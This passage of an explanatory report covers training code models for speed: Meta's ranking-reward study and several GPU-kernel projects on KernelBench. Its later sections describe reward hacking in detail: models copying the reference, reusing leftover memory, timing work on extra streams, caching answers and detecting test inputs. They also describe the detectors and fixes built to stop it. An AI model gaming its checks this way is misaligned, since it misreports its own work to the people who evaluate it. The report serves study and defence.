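| Choice of test problems, CWM 32B, 10,000 updates | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 2.3 |

Comparing two single runs on the same test problems requires multiplying the half-width by √2. For CWM at p50, this gives 2.0 points after 10,000 updates but 6.2 points after 5,000, so a comparison halfway through training could easily lead to choosing the wrong reward.

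The main gain is much larger than this variation. CWM's p50 score is 19.7 points higher with the top-30 reward than after ordinary training, and 14.8 points higher than after pass/fail training on the new tests. Combining the training and test-problem uncertainties gives a half-width of 4.7 points, so both differences are clear. CWM's 4.9-point gain from the new tests alone is borderline by this standard.

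Pooling the repeated runs gives a steadier estimate, but it assumes that results vary by about the same amount in every set-up. They may vary more with a sparse speed reward than with a pass/fail reward, and pooling would hide that difference.

### The extra training time

Speed training takes longer mainly because every program must run on the optimisation tests. These tests added about 15 per cent to the time needed to generate and score rollouts. Over the whole training run, pass/fail training on all the new tests took about 25 per cent longer than on the original ones. Switching from pass/fail to the top-30 reward changed the total by less than 5 per cent, since calculating a rank from recorded times takes very little computation.

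Longer training time does not explain the gain from the top-30 reward. Chambon and colleagues also compared Qwen 2.5 7B after 7,000 updates using the top-30 reward to the same model after 10,000 updates of ordinary training. Correctness was about equal, but p30 was 17.6 per cent with the top-30 reward and 7.7 per cent with ordinary training. Each top-30 update takes 25 to 30 per cent more time, so the 7,000-update run would take about 90 per cent as long as the ordinary one, which gives ordinary training a slight advantage in the comparison.

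Even when training time is equal, training for speed requires more computation on the separate processors that run the tests. Someone also has to build the optimisation tests and time the human solutions before training begins, although later runs can reuse the tests and timings.

### Changing the clock after training

Chambon and colleagues report in their abstract that speed training improved on ordinary training by up to 100 to 200 per cent when the timing sandbox was "degraded". They got this result by recalculating scores after training, and did not train any model in a degraded sandbox.

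For the evaluation, the service runs the programs from all the models and the human solutions in one shuffled set, so that a busy period doesn't affect only one model. The researchers store every running time, so they can calculate new scores without running the programs again.

They changed the stored human times with the formula

new human time = α × old human time + β

and left the times of the model-written programs as they were. Lower values of α or β make the human solutions look faster and the models' programs look slower by comparison, as if the service had slowed down since the human solutions ran. Higher values imitate a faster service.

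The CWM models stayed in mostly the same order throughout, with ordinary training last, pass/fail training with optimisation tests next, and the best speed rewards first. With a very fast simulated service, even ordinary programs ranked near the top, and the top-30 model's relative lead over ordinary training shrank to about 15 per cent at p50 and 50 to 60 per cent at p10. With a slower service, this lead grew rapidly.

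Part of that growth comes from the falling score of the ordinary model. The p10 scores already given for two values of the constant in the timing correction show the effect:

| CWM 32B, p10 | Ordinary training | Top-30 reward | Difference | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger constant | 38.8% | 57.8% | 19.0 points | 49% |
| Smaller constant | 1.2% | 4.2% | 3.0 points | 250% |

The relative gain became five times as large, while the difference in percentage points fell by more than four fifths. A 200 per cent gain under a slow clock can therefore mean only a few more successful programs per hundred.

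The recalculation cannot show how well the models would learn on an unreliable service. Timing errors during training would change the rewards, and so change the model, but the formula changes only the scores of models trained on the isolated service.

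## What the speed-trained models learned

A model trained for speed may have learned to choose better algorithms, as when program A's tally replaces program C's double loop. Or it may use the same algorithms and save time on details such as reading the input. Higher speed scores do not show which happened, so Chambon and colleagues compared individual programs to find out what their models had learned.

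### The fastest of twenty

The researchers compared two versions of CWM 32B, one trained to write programs that rank high in speed among human solutions and the other with ordinary pass/fail training. Each model wrote 20 programs for each of the 302 test problems, and they kept its fastest correct one. On 39 problems neither model had a correct program, and on 12 only one did. On another 27 the two models' fastest programs differed in running time by less than 1 per cent. The speed-trained model was faster on 200 of the remaining 224 problems, or 89 per cent.

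OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS 120B then classified the differences. For each pair, it received the problem and the two programs, with the programs in random order and no indication of which model had written which. It had to pick the faster program and choose one main reason for the difference. It judged every pair ten times, and the researchers dropped the pairs for which it picked the right program fewer than three times, leaving 174.

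| Main reason the speed-trained model won | Share of the 174 pairs | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | 47% | Reading the whole input at once instead of line by line |
| Constant-factor savings | 34% | Ending a loop early, not building an intermediate list |
| Refined algorithm | 6% | Binary search instead of checking every item |
| Mathematical shortcut | 6% | A formula instead of a loop |
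| Better data structure | 2% | A heap instead of a list |
| Different algorithm | 1% | Dynamic programming instead of brute force |

The remaining 4 per cent or so probably includes wins for the pass/fail model.

In about four fifths of the pairs, the speedup therefore came from input handling or constant-factor savings. This is a plausible result of rewarding time alone. Nearly every program has to read its input, so training can reward and reinforce the same input-handling trick on many problems, whereas a mathematical shortcut usually helps with only one.

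The judge also recorded whether the faster program belonged to a better complexity class. In 13 per cent of the classified pairs, or about 23 problems, the speed-trained model's program was faster and in a better class. On hard problems the share was 25 per cent.

Some of these improvements are large. In one problem, two players take turns drawing cards from a deck and keep the last card they drew. One wants the final two cards to be far apart in value and the other wants them close. The pass/fail model's program searches through the possible moves, while the speed-trained model's program calculates the answer from the last two cards in the deck and one starting card. This cut the total running time from 55.1 to 9.2 seconds. In another problem, the speed-trained model replaced a general method for solving systems of equations with one that only keeps track of connected groups. The time fell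 from 46.4 to 28.5 seconds.

Chambon and colleagues describe both programs as the known, intended solutions, and CWM may have seen such solutions before. Its earlier training included model-written programs for problems from the same DeepMind collection, and the researchers cannot rule out an overlap with their test problems. Both versions of CWM started from the same model, so earlier exposure alone doesn't explain why one wrote faster code. But it is unclear whether speed training taught the model to work out shortcuts or to recall them.

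### How reliable the judge was

The judge correctly identified the faster program only 68 per cent of the time. The rule requiring at least three correct answers in ten is also lenient, since a judge that guessed at random would meet it for about 95 per cent of pairs. The rule removed the pairs on which the judge gave at most two correct answers in ten. If the 68 per cent is an average over all 224 pairs, the judge must therefore have been right at least 82 per cent of the time on the pairs that remained.

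The researchers also checked the labels by hand. For the classified pairs, the judge had correctly decided whether the faster program had a better complexity class 94.8 per cent of the time.

The 50 unclassified pairs, 22 per cent of the total, are a larger concern. Chambon and colleagues suspect that they contain more of the interesting improvements, because changes to input handling are easy to spot. But even if all 50 involved a better algorithm, input handling and constant-factor savings would still account for about 141 of the 224 pairs, or 63 per cent. The judge also had to choose one main category, so a program with both a better algorithm and faster input handling counts only once.

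A label such as "mathematical shortcut" is also a poor guide to the time saved. In one problem, a car must choose its speed at each moment to travel as far as possible. A human solution tries up to 21 speeds at each step, while the speed-trained model uses a direct formula. There are at most 100 steps, so the total time fell only from 13.1 to 12.7 seconds. In another comparison with the same label, the time fell from 17.7 to 17.4 seconds. Chambon and colleagues say that the two programs in that second comparison have the same complexity and that the model's version is simply cleaner.

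### Against the fastest humans

The researchers made the same comparison using the fastest correct human solution on file for each problem. The human solutions had a better complexity class than the pass/fail model's in 22 per cent of classified pairs, while the speed-trained model's did in 13 per cent. In their abstract, Chambon and colleagues give 28 and 14 per cent, which makes the model look slightly further behind. In either case, the difference is based on a few dozen problems, and the model's 13 per cent alone has a sampling error of about 5 points.

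Humans beat the pass/fail model with a mathematical shortcut in 16 per cent of cases and with a refined algorithm in 11 per cent. The speed-trained model beat it with each method in 6 per cent of cases.

The human solution was faster than the speed-trained model's on 153 of 227 problems (67 per cent). Humans won through a better complexity class in 16 per cent of the classified pairs, and the model did so in 7 per cent. The two were about even on easy problems, but humans won 70 per cent of the time on hard ones. Better input handling gave the model the win in 12 per cent of the classified pairs.

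The judge was less reliable here, correctly identifying the faster program only 59 per cent of the time, because the running times were closer together. This makes the reasons for the wins less certain, but it doesn't affect the count of 153, which comes from measured times.

The comparison was also uneven because it set the best of about 160 human solutions per problem, on average, against the best of 20 from the model. With more samples, the model would probably have won some of these comparisons. On the other hand, comparing running times favors the model by leaving out the problems it failed to solve, since every problem has a correct human solution.

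### Faster programs on LiveCodeBench

All of these programs solve problems from the same collection as the training problems. To see whether the gains carried over, Chambon and colleagues also tested the models on 287 problems from LiveCodeBench. Its tests are too short for time limits to distinguish the models, so they used a win rate instead.

Each model writes 20 programs per problem. The researchers discard the wrong ones, sort the rest by running time and take the middle one. The win rate is the share of problems, excluding draws, on which the new model's middle program is faster than the other model's. Two equally fast models would each score about 50 per cent. A second version compares each model's fastest correct program instead.

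The table gives the results for CWM 32B. The opponent is always the model that had ordinary pass/fail training on the original tests.

| Training | pass@1 | Wins, middle program | Wins, fastest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, original tests | 56.4% | – | – |
| Pass/fail, with new correctness tests | 55.3% | 73.0% | 62.1% |
| Pass/fail, with all new tests | 55.2% | 69.3% | 60.4% |
| Speed reward, only tests under 0.5 s | 54.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |
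| Speed reward, top 50% of ranks | 54.2% | 80.7% | 68.1% |
| Speed reward, top 30% of ranks | 53.9% | 82.9% | 66.3% |

The highest win rate, 83.0 per cent, is the one in the abstract. But the models trained on the new tests without a speed reward already won 69 to 73 per cent of the comparisons, so the speed reward added roughly 10 to 14 points. On Qwen 2.5 32B it added almost nothing, as the win rate was 72.5 per cent with pass/fail training on all the new tests and 72.9 per cent with the top-30 reward. On Qwen 2.5 7B the win rate rose from 62.1 to 68.5 per cent.

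The win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. A model whose programs were 2 per cent faster on every problem would win nearly all the comparisons if the timing were precise enough. With such short tests, many of the wins may come from faster input handling or less start-up work. The published win rates don't distinguish these savings from better algorithms.

Win rates were lower for the fastest programs, so someone who can run 20 programs from the ordinary model and keep the fastest gets part of the benefit without any speed training. The top-30 model still won 66.3 per cent of these comparisons, so sampling did not fully make up for the lack of speed training.

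### Fewer correct answers

CWM wrote faster code on LiveCodeBench after training with the top-30 reward, but its pass@1 was 2.5 points lower than after ordinary training. The loss was concentrated in the hard problems, where pass@1 fell from 29.8 to 25.8 per cent.

Chambon and colleagues offer two explanations. The hard problems on LiveCodeBench are much harder than those in training, so solving them may compete with making the code fast. The evaluation also counts brute-force solutions as correct, even when a programming contest would reject them as too slow.

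Their own results for Qwen 2.5 7B partly support the second explanation. The table shows pass@1 (%) on LiveCodeBench under different time limits per test.

| Training | 10 s | 2 s | 1 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pass/fail | 44.2 | 42.0 | 40.1 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| Top-30 reward | 40.6 | 40.2 | 38.5 | 36.6 | 29.6 |
| Difference | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A two-second limit halves the ordinary model's lead, so many of its extra correct programs were slow. But the speed-trained model never overtakes the ordinary one. Larger tests might change that, as the researchers expect, but they did not build any for LiveCodeBench.

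The paper also argues that the speed-trained models can still solve the problems, because their pass@10 hardly changed. For CWM it was 66.3 per cent after ordinary training, 65.6 per cent with the top-30 reward and 66.3 per cent with the top-50 reward. On hard problems the top-50 model matched the ordinary model at 44.7 per cent, and the top-30 model was about 3 per cent lower.

However, pass@10 is not very sensitive to this kind of loss. If a model's chance of solving a problem falls from 30 to 25 per cent per attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts falls only from 97 to 94 per cent. The stable pass@10 shows that the model has not lost whole groups of problems, but someone who takes its first answer still gets a wrong program more often. Chambon and colleagues expect further training to restore the first-answer score, but have not tested this.

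They add that the loss may not be statistically meaningful, because LiveCodeBench is about as small as their own test set, where the choice of problems alone gives an uncertainty of 4.3 points. But both models answered the same problems, so much of this variation cancels out. The variation between training runs is more relevant, and it is about 1.6 points for the difference between two CWM runs. If it is similar on LiveCodeBench, a loss of 2.5 points is more than chance would explain.

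Chambon and colleagues list 29 other training set-ups for the three models, and every one scored below ordinary training on LiveCodeBench. These comparisons are not independent, because each model has only one baseline, but it would be surprising if all three baselines were unusually lucky.

The speed reward explains at most part of the loss, though. Pass/fail training with the new tests had already lowered CWM's score to about 55 per cent overall, and to between 26.7 and 27.3 per cent on hard problems. Switching from pass/fail training on all the new tests to the top-30 reward lowered the overall score by another 1.3 points, which could be chance. On hard problems, more than half of the drop occurred without any reward for speed.

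### Programs without an interface

The speed-trained models also learned to leave out parts of a program that other code may need. Some LiveCodeBench problems ask for a class with a particular method, which the benchmark's test program calls. Creating the class and calling the method takes a little time. In training, a program only had to read an input and print an output, so the models could drop the class without failing a test.

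Chambon and colleagues noticed that their models tended to remove class wrappers, method calls and unused interface code, so they ran LiveCodeBench in a form that passes inputs and outputs as text. The scores above therefore don't include failures from a missing class, and the researchers don't report how often these would have occurred. They attribute the tendency partly to the speed reward and partly to the Qwen models not having been trained earlier to follow instructions. They suggest adding such training or requiring programs to keep a given interface.

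Readability is harder to test for than a missing interface. One problem asks how many ways three sticks can be lengthened to form a triangle. The fastest human solution on file is eight lines long and uses a short loop. The speed-trained model replaced the loop with formulas, which made its program 1.28 times as fast and about five times as long. In other examples, the model's code is shorter and clearer than the human version. Readability did not affect the reward, and Chambon and colleagues did not measure whether it improved or declined overall.

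### Limits of the study

Every program in the study is a single Python file that solves a self-contained problem. Chambon and colleagues did not train on large code bases or other programming languages, or for lower memory use. They used only about 1,000 training problems, compared with 81,000 in CWM's original reinforcement learning. They expect more problems to increase the gains, but a larger set would need more optimisation tests and more measured human solutions.

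The ranking reward would be hard to use for most other software, because a function in a company's code base usually has one correct version rather than hundreds. The researchers suggest generating the reference programs with a model instead. A fixed time limit needs no reference programs, but someone would still have to choose the limit for each task.

They also propose training a second model to estimate the value of a change, so that algorithmic improvements would earn more reward. At present, a program that reads its input faster can earn as much as one with a better algorithm. The new reward would depend on the second model's judgement, and GPT-OSS often failed even to identify the faster of two programs.

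The classification covers one speed-trained version of one model, and all the results come from one laboratory, which used its own tests and timing service. No independent replication appears to have been published as of early October 2026.

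## GPU kernels that passed the tests without doing the work

The Meta study trained models on short Python programs for ordinary processors. Other groups have applied speed rewards to kernels for graphics processors (GPUs). In several of these projects, some of the highest-scoring kernels skipped part or all of the computation, or did it while the timer was stopped.

### How KernelBench scores a kernel

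Most of this work uses *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 250 tasks written in PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. The first 100 tasks are single operations, such as multiplying two matrices. Another 100 chain several operations, and the last 50 are complete neural networks. The model receives working PyTorch code and must write a faster replacement, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming its GPUs. PyTorch is hard to beat on common operations because it already calls expertly tuned kernels. Gains often come from fusion, which combines several operations in one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to memory and read back.

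The evaluation runs the PyTorch version and the new kernel on five random inputs of a fixed size and accepts the kernel if its outputs match PyTorch's within a tolerance. It then averages the time of 100 runs to calculate the speedup. In February 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on fewer than a fifth of the tasks.

A kernel that fails KernelBench's correctness check gets no credit for speed. But a solution can interfere with the check and the timer more easily than in competitive programming, where each program runs as a separate process and the clock stops when that process ends. A KernelBench solution runs in the same Python process as the reference code, the timer and the correctness check.

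### Sakana's CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim that the system produces kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. The system used existing models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, to propose kernels, and an evolutionary search to improve the fastest ones. Sakana did not train a model with reinforcement learning.

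Users on X soon found that the claims were wrong. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a reposted news report, reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown instead of a speedup. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found an error in the code and pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with very different results, which should have been a warning.

Sakana then confirmed that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", as quoted in the trade-press article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). In a number of cases, the exploit let kernels avoid the correctness check.

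*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory flaw in KernelBench that has this effect and may be the same one. The evaluation ran the PyTorch version first and the new kernel immediately afterwards. The new kernel's output could therefore be assigned the block of memory that still contained PyTorch's correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass, because the rest was already there. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first.

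The Sakana case shows that a faulty evaluation can distort the results of a search even if no model is trained on its scores. A system that generates many kernels and keeps the highest-scoring ones will also keep those that score well only because of a flaw in the evaluation.

### Kevin: copying the reference

Baronio and colleagues, who worked at Stanford University and the company Cognition AI, trained a model on the same kind of task. They started from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and used GRPO on 180 KernelBench tasks. A kernel that fails the correctness check scores 0, and a correct one scores

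score = 0.3 + speedup over PyTorch.

The model has four turns per attempt and receives the error message or speedup from each turn before the next. Each turn's reward is its own score plus a discounted share of the scores from later turns, so a broken kernel gets some reward if it leads to a good one.

This reward can give a higher score for copying the PyTorch code than for writing a correct new kernel. A model that returns the code unchanged gets a speedup of 1 and a score of 1.3, while a correct new kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch scores 0.8. Going by the published averages, QwQ-32B's successful attempts before training ran at roughly 0.7 times PyTorch's speed, so its typical correct kernel would have scored less than a copy.

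The researchers first saw frequent copying in smaller models, such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. These models rarely wrote a correct kernel, so a copy was often the only answer in its group with a positive reward. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gave that copy a large advantage. The stronger QwQ-32B succeeded without cheating more often, but some hacks remained. The researchers gave zero reward to any code that matched certain patterns.

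| What the code did | What the rule prohibits |
|---|---|
| Called the PyTorch operation it was meant to replace | PyTorch's neural-network modules and functions |
| Tried its own kernel and used PyTorch if that failed | Error-handling statements |
| Inherited the reference code and added nothing | The placeholder statement used for an empty class |

The first rule also covers partial copying. On tasks with several operations, the model sometimes fused the fast steps and left the slow one, such as a convolution, to PyTorch.

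Baronio and colleagues also enlarged the inputs of many tasks, because the fixed time needed to start a kernel had made up much of the running time. They tested the model on 100 tasks they had not used in training, 80 of them newly written. For each task, they ran 16 attempts of eight turns each and kept the fastest correct kernel.

| Model | Tasks solved | Mean speedup, failures count as 0 | Implied mean on solved tasks |
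|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53 | about 0.9 |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10 | about 1.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78 | about 2.1 |

Training therefore improved both correctness and speed. But Kevin's lead over o4-mini comes from solving more tasks, since o4-mini's working kernels were faster on average. The 1.10 figure also depends on having 128 kernels to choose from, while the average over single eight-turn attempts was 0.40.

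### CUDA-L1: work outside the timer

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, also trained a model to speed up KernelBench tasks. They first fine-tuned it on working CUDA code, then used reinforcement learning with the speedup as the reward. During that stage, the prompt included earlier kernels and their scores, so the model could compare them before writing a new one.

The most serious problem for Li and colleagues was a fault in KernelBench's timer. A program sends work to a GPU through queues called streams, and different streams can run at the same time. KernelBench placed its start and stop signals in the main stream. The model learned to create extra streams and run the computation in them, so the main stream reached the stop signal while the real work was still running. Of the 250 kernels in the first version, 82 did this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, a figure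 the researchers call entirely artificial.

The researchers fixed the timer by making it wait for every stream to finish before stopping. The current version of the paper, accepted at the ICLR 2026 conference, reports a mean speedup of 3.12 and a median of 1.42 over ordinary PyTorch on an NVIDIA A100. The mean depends heavily on a few tasks. The largest speedups at the first two difficulty levels were 65.8 and 120, and without those two kernels the mean would be about 2.4.

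Some of the large gains are real. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix, and the PyTorch version first builds the full diagonal matrix, which is almost all zeros. The model's version instead multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, and runs 64 times as fast.

Li and colleagues describe three other hacks. Some kernels returned a placeholder that computed the answer only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users discovered this hack, and the evaluation now requires an ordinary PyTorch output with memory already allocated on the right device. Other kernels made the task smaller, for example by processing fewer examples at once. A third group stored an earlier result and returned it when a new input occupied the same memory address, similar to how the Alibaba model cached its answers between repeated runs.

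The researchers added three general defences. When a kernel's reward jumps, a second language model examines the code for signs of cheating. This model also receives the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks, which grows as the researchers find new ones. The training system also limits rewards to within 1.5 standard deviations of the mean.

For example, suppose four kernels have measured speedups of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 18, and the last speedup is fake. If speedups across training have a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, this limit reduces the 18 to 1.4.

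| Measured speedup | Advantage without smoothing | Advantage with smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.59 | −1.18 |
| 1.1 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| 1.2 | −0.56 | +0.17 |
| 18 (fake) | +1.73 | +1.52 |

Without smoothing, the fake result makes the three genuine kernels look equally bad. Smoothing restores the differences between them and gives the best one a positive advantage. But the fake still gets the largest advantage, so smoothing cannot replace detection. However, the checking model responds only to sharp increases, so a hack that gains a few per cent at a time might not trigger it.

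### GPT-5: kernels that do nothing useful

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues at the company Makora started with a much stronger model in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026). They trained it to write kernels in Triton, a Python-like language, using about 1,000 problems from public code repositories. The baseline was TorchInductor, PyTorch's own compiler, which already fuses many operations.

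A wrong kernel earns 0. A correct one earns between 0 and 1 according to

reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8)).

A correct kernel gets a reward of 0.55 if it matches the compiler's speed, 0.77 if it is twice as fast, and 0.99 if it is five times as fast. Because the reward cannot exceed 1, a faked hundredfold speedup gets hardly more than a real fivefold one.

Tehrani and colleagues list six kinds of hack:

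| Hack | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the original PyTorch operation |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then copies the result with a custom kernel |
| No-op kernel | Adds zeros or multiplies by ones |
| Unused output | Runs a custom kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a custom kernel but never calls it |

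All six can produce correct outputs because PyTorch still does the real computation. The first check is therefore a reachability analysis, which examines the code without running it. It starts where the evaluation would enter the program and follows every function and class the code refers to. If it doesn't reach a custom kernel, the reward is 0.

The first check catches a forgotten kernel, or a baseline kernel with no custom code. The other four hacks refer to a custom kernel, so they should pass. Even a ghost optimisation passes, because the analysis follows names and does not test whether a condition can ever be true. Catching these hacks depends on the second check, in which GPT-5 compares the code with a list of known hacks and can also report new kinds. The researchers were also training GPT-5, so the judge may share blind spots with the model it checks. The paper gives no error rate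 for the judge.

Given one attempt at each of 264 tasks from an extended KernelBench, the trained model produced correct kernels for 77.0 per cent, up from 43.7 per cent before training. The share of tasks on which it beat the compiler rose from 14.8 to 21.8 per cent, but the share of correct kernels that beat the compiler fell from about 34 to 28 per cent. The typical correct kernel improved from 0.73 to 0.81 times the compiler's speed, so it was still slower. Tehrani and colleagues explain that their reward put little weight on speed and that the newly solved tasks included harder ones.

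Makora's full agent, which includes the trained model as one component and searches through many kernels, solved up to 97.4 per cent of the tasks and achieved an average speedup of 2.12 times. The study didn't include a training run without the two checks, so it doesn't show how much they contributed.

### Why matching outputs can mislead

To justify their choice of five random inputs, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated kernels on five inputs and then on 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed every time and 19 gave wrong values every time. The rest failed to compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. Since no kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others, five seemed to be enough.

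That conclusion holds for ordinary mistakes, which tend to spoil every output. Reinforcement learning favours whatever passes, including errors that five inputs rarely expose. If a wrong kernel fails on a fraction q of random inputs, it passes n of them with probability

(1 − q)ⁿ.

A kernel that fails on a tenth of inputs has a 59 per cent chance of passing a test on five random inputs and a 0.003 per cent chance of passing one on 100. Li and colleagues therefore used 1,000 inputs for CUDA-L1. But using more inputs does not help if the random inputs never include the kind that exposes the error.

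Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report an example in *KernelBench-Verified*. One KernelBench task is ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The test inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output was identical to the input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned any input of the test's size unchanged, for a measured speedup of 374 times. For any other size, it ran a correct kernel. The sample task in the original KernelBench paper uses random inputs that include negative numbers, so this flaw may not affect every task or version of the benchmark.

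The fixed size helps such a kernel detect the test, but varying the size would not have exposed it. Zhang and colleagues kept the sizes fixed, because writing a kernel for one size is a normal and useful optimisation, and changed the values instead. Their hidden tests use the original values and the same values multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Multiplying by −1 caught most of the failures. Because the sizes stay fixed, a kernel that gives wrong answers at other sizes can still pass.

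The numerical tolerance can also let a kernel pass without doing the work. Tests need some tolerance because GPU kernels may add numbers in a different order from PyTorch and round differently, so an exact comparison would reject good code. Under a common rule, a kernel passes if its error is at most t + t × |correct value|, where t is the tolerance. Suppose a task is to average 10,000 random numbers between 0 and 1. The answer will be close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.0029. The table shows how often a kernel that ignores its input and returns 0.5 would pass.

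| Tolerance t | Largest accepted error | Passes one input | Passes five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.0015 | 40% | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00015 | 4% | almost never |

Some of CUDA-L1's cached answers passed the check for the same reason. If the correct outputs for two inputs are nearly equal, the answer cached for the first can pass as the answer for the second. *The FM Agent* (2025), a study of an optimisation agent, tightened KernelBench's tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.001. A stricter tolerance catches more shortcuts but rejects more kernels that use fast, slightly less precise arithmetic.

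Zhang and colleagues removed three tasks whose correct output is zero for every input. On those tasks, a kernel that always returns zero, like program D in the pair-counting example, is correct and extremely fast. Contest tests can also pass wrong programs, but KernelBench has no collection of known wrong kernels for measuring how often its tests do.

### Why bans leave other hacks open

Kevin's rules prohibit particular ways of writing code, so a model can still leave the work to PyTorch by writing different code. Baronio and colleagues banned error-handling statements because they let a kernel fall back on PyTorch, but the ghost optimisation in the GPT-5 study falls back on it through an ordinary condition that is always true. A model can also meet a requirement to include a custom kernel by writing one that adds zeros.

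Bans can also reject legitimate code. Error handling and empty classes have good uses, and calling PyTorch for one step may be the best choice if PyTorch's kernel is already close to optimal. These bans make sense for training a model to write its own kernels, but they would be a poor way to judge whether code is useful.

Fixing the measurement blocks more variants of an exploit, because the fix works however the model writes the code. Once the timer waits for all streams, moving work to another stream no longer saves any measured time. Running the new kernel before the reference likewise prevents any kernel from copying the reference's answer from memory. But each fix addresses only one weakness. Waiting for all streams, for example, doesn't stop a kernel from skipping the ReLU when the test inputs contain no negative numbers.

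A language model can check the code for a wider range of tricks. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 inspect the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch under their stricter evaluation. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers read those six and found that four were hacks and two were legitimate. After they removed the test inputs and settings from the prompts and generated new kernels, the four hacks no longer worked. Hacks that only one model flagged, or that both missed, could have remained.

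Zhang and colleagues warn that a system that revises its kernels over several rounds, such as CUDA Agent, could learn which hidden test a kernel failed and adjust to that test without fixing the error. The four versions of the input they test with are also fixed and now public, so a model could learn to anticipate them. The researchers suggest having a language model read each kernel and write new tests that target that kernel's assumptions.

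### The baseline can inflate a speedup too

A kernel can pass every test, do all the work and still get too much credit if the PyTorch version is unnecessarily slow. Since 2020, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered TF32, a mode that multiplies matrices up to eight times as fast by using specialised circuits and slightly lower precision. PyTorch users can enable it with a single setting, but KernelBench left it off. A generated kernel could therefore turn on TF32, call the same NVIDIA library as PyTorch and record a large speedup.

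Zhang and colleagues enabled TF32 for the PyTorch baseline and tested seven models in May 2026, with five samples per task. They averaged speedups with the geometric mean, which is less sensitive to extreme values than an ordinary average. Across 100 tasks, one fake 374-fold speedup adds about 3.7 to the ordinary average but raises the geometric mean by about 6 per cent.

GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models, had an average speedup of 1.43 under the original evaluation and 0.88 under the new one. On single operations, the hidden tests lowered its average from 1.37 to 1.17, and enabling TF32 in the baseline lowered it further, to 0.90. On chains of operations, enabling TF32 alone lowered the average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then lowered it only slightly, to 0.85. Most of the overall drop therefore came from the fairer baseline rather than from catching hacks.

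Although its average was 0.88, GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53 per cent of the tasks, and a developer could keep those kernels and use PyTorch for the rest. In a separate test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the specialised circuits by default, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on chains of operations. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to fusion. They compared the kernels with ordinary PyTorch rather than its compiler, which also fuses operations, so the advantage over a well-configured system would probably be smaller.

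Other groups have also revised the benchmark. In September 2025, the researchers behind Sakana's system followed it with robust-kbench, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, uses language models to help verify kernels. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2025 survey that found KernelBench overestimated correctness on single operations by 31 per cent. In 2026, KernelBench's own developers released version 0.1, with larger inputs and several random distributions. Zhang and colleagues expect many published results to change substantially under their evaluation, but they did not retest Kevin, CUDA-L1 or Makora's model.

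## Reward scales for tasks with unequal room for speedup

Raw speedup can be a poor reward even when every speedup is genuine. One task may start from a carelessly written loop that a small change makes 20 times as fast, while another starts from well-tuned code that nobody could speed up by more than 20 per cent.

Suppose that on each of two tasks, half of a model's programs run only as fast as the starting code and the other half reach the best possible speed. On the first task the rewards are 1 and 20, so the fast programs have an advantage of 9.5. On the second the rewards are 1 and 1.2, so the advantage is 0.1. The first task therefore gets 95 times the weight in training, although the model did equally well on both.

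Dividing by the standard deviation, as common versions of GRPO do, gives the two tasks equal weight. But one extreme speedup can still leave all the other programs in its group with nearly the same score, as the fake 18-fold speedup did in the CUDA-L1 example. Chambon and colleagues avoided the problem by ranking programs against many human solutions. Other projects in 2026 had no such collections and rescaled the speedup itself.

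### CUDA Agent: a few reward levels

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, trained ByteDance's Seed1.6, a model with 230 billion parameters, to replace PyTorch code with faster GPU kernels. They prepared 6,000 training tasks, some of them by chaining up to five PyTorch operations. The model can compile, test and time its kernel over as many as 150 turns. Its reward depends on two baselines, ordinary PyTorch and PyTorch's compiler:

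| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct, takes over 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch | 2 |
| Correct, takes over 5% less time than both baselines | 3 |

A kernel that is 6 per cent faster than both baselines gets the same reward as one that is ten times as fast, so no single task can dominate. The 5 per cent margin also keeps small timing errors from counting as improvements. To reduce those errors, the system times kernels on a separate pool of 128 GPUs, uses warm-up runs, and averages repeated measurements.

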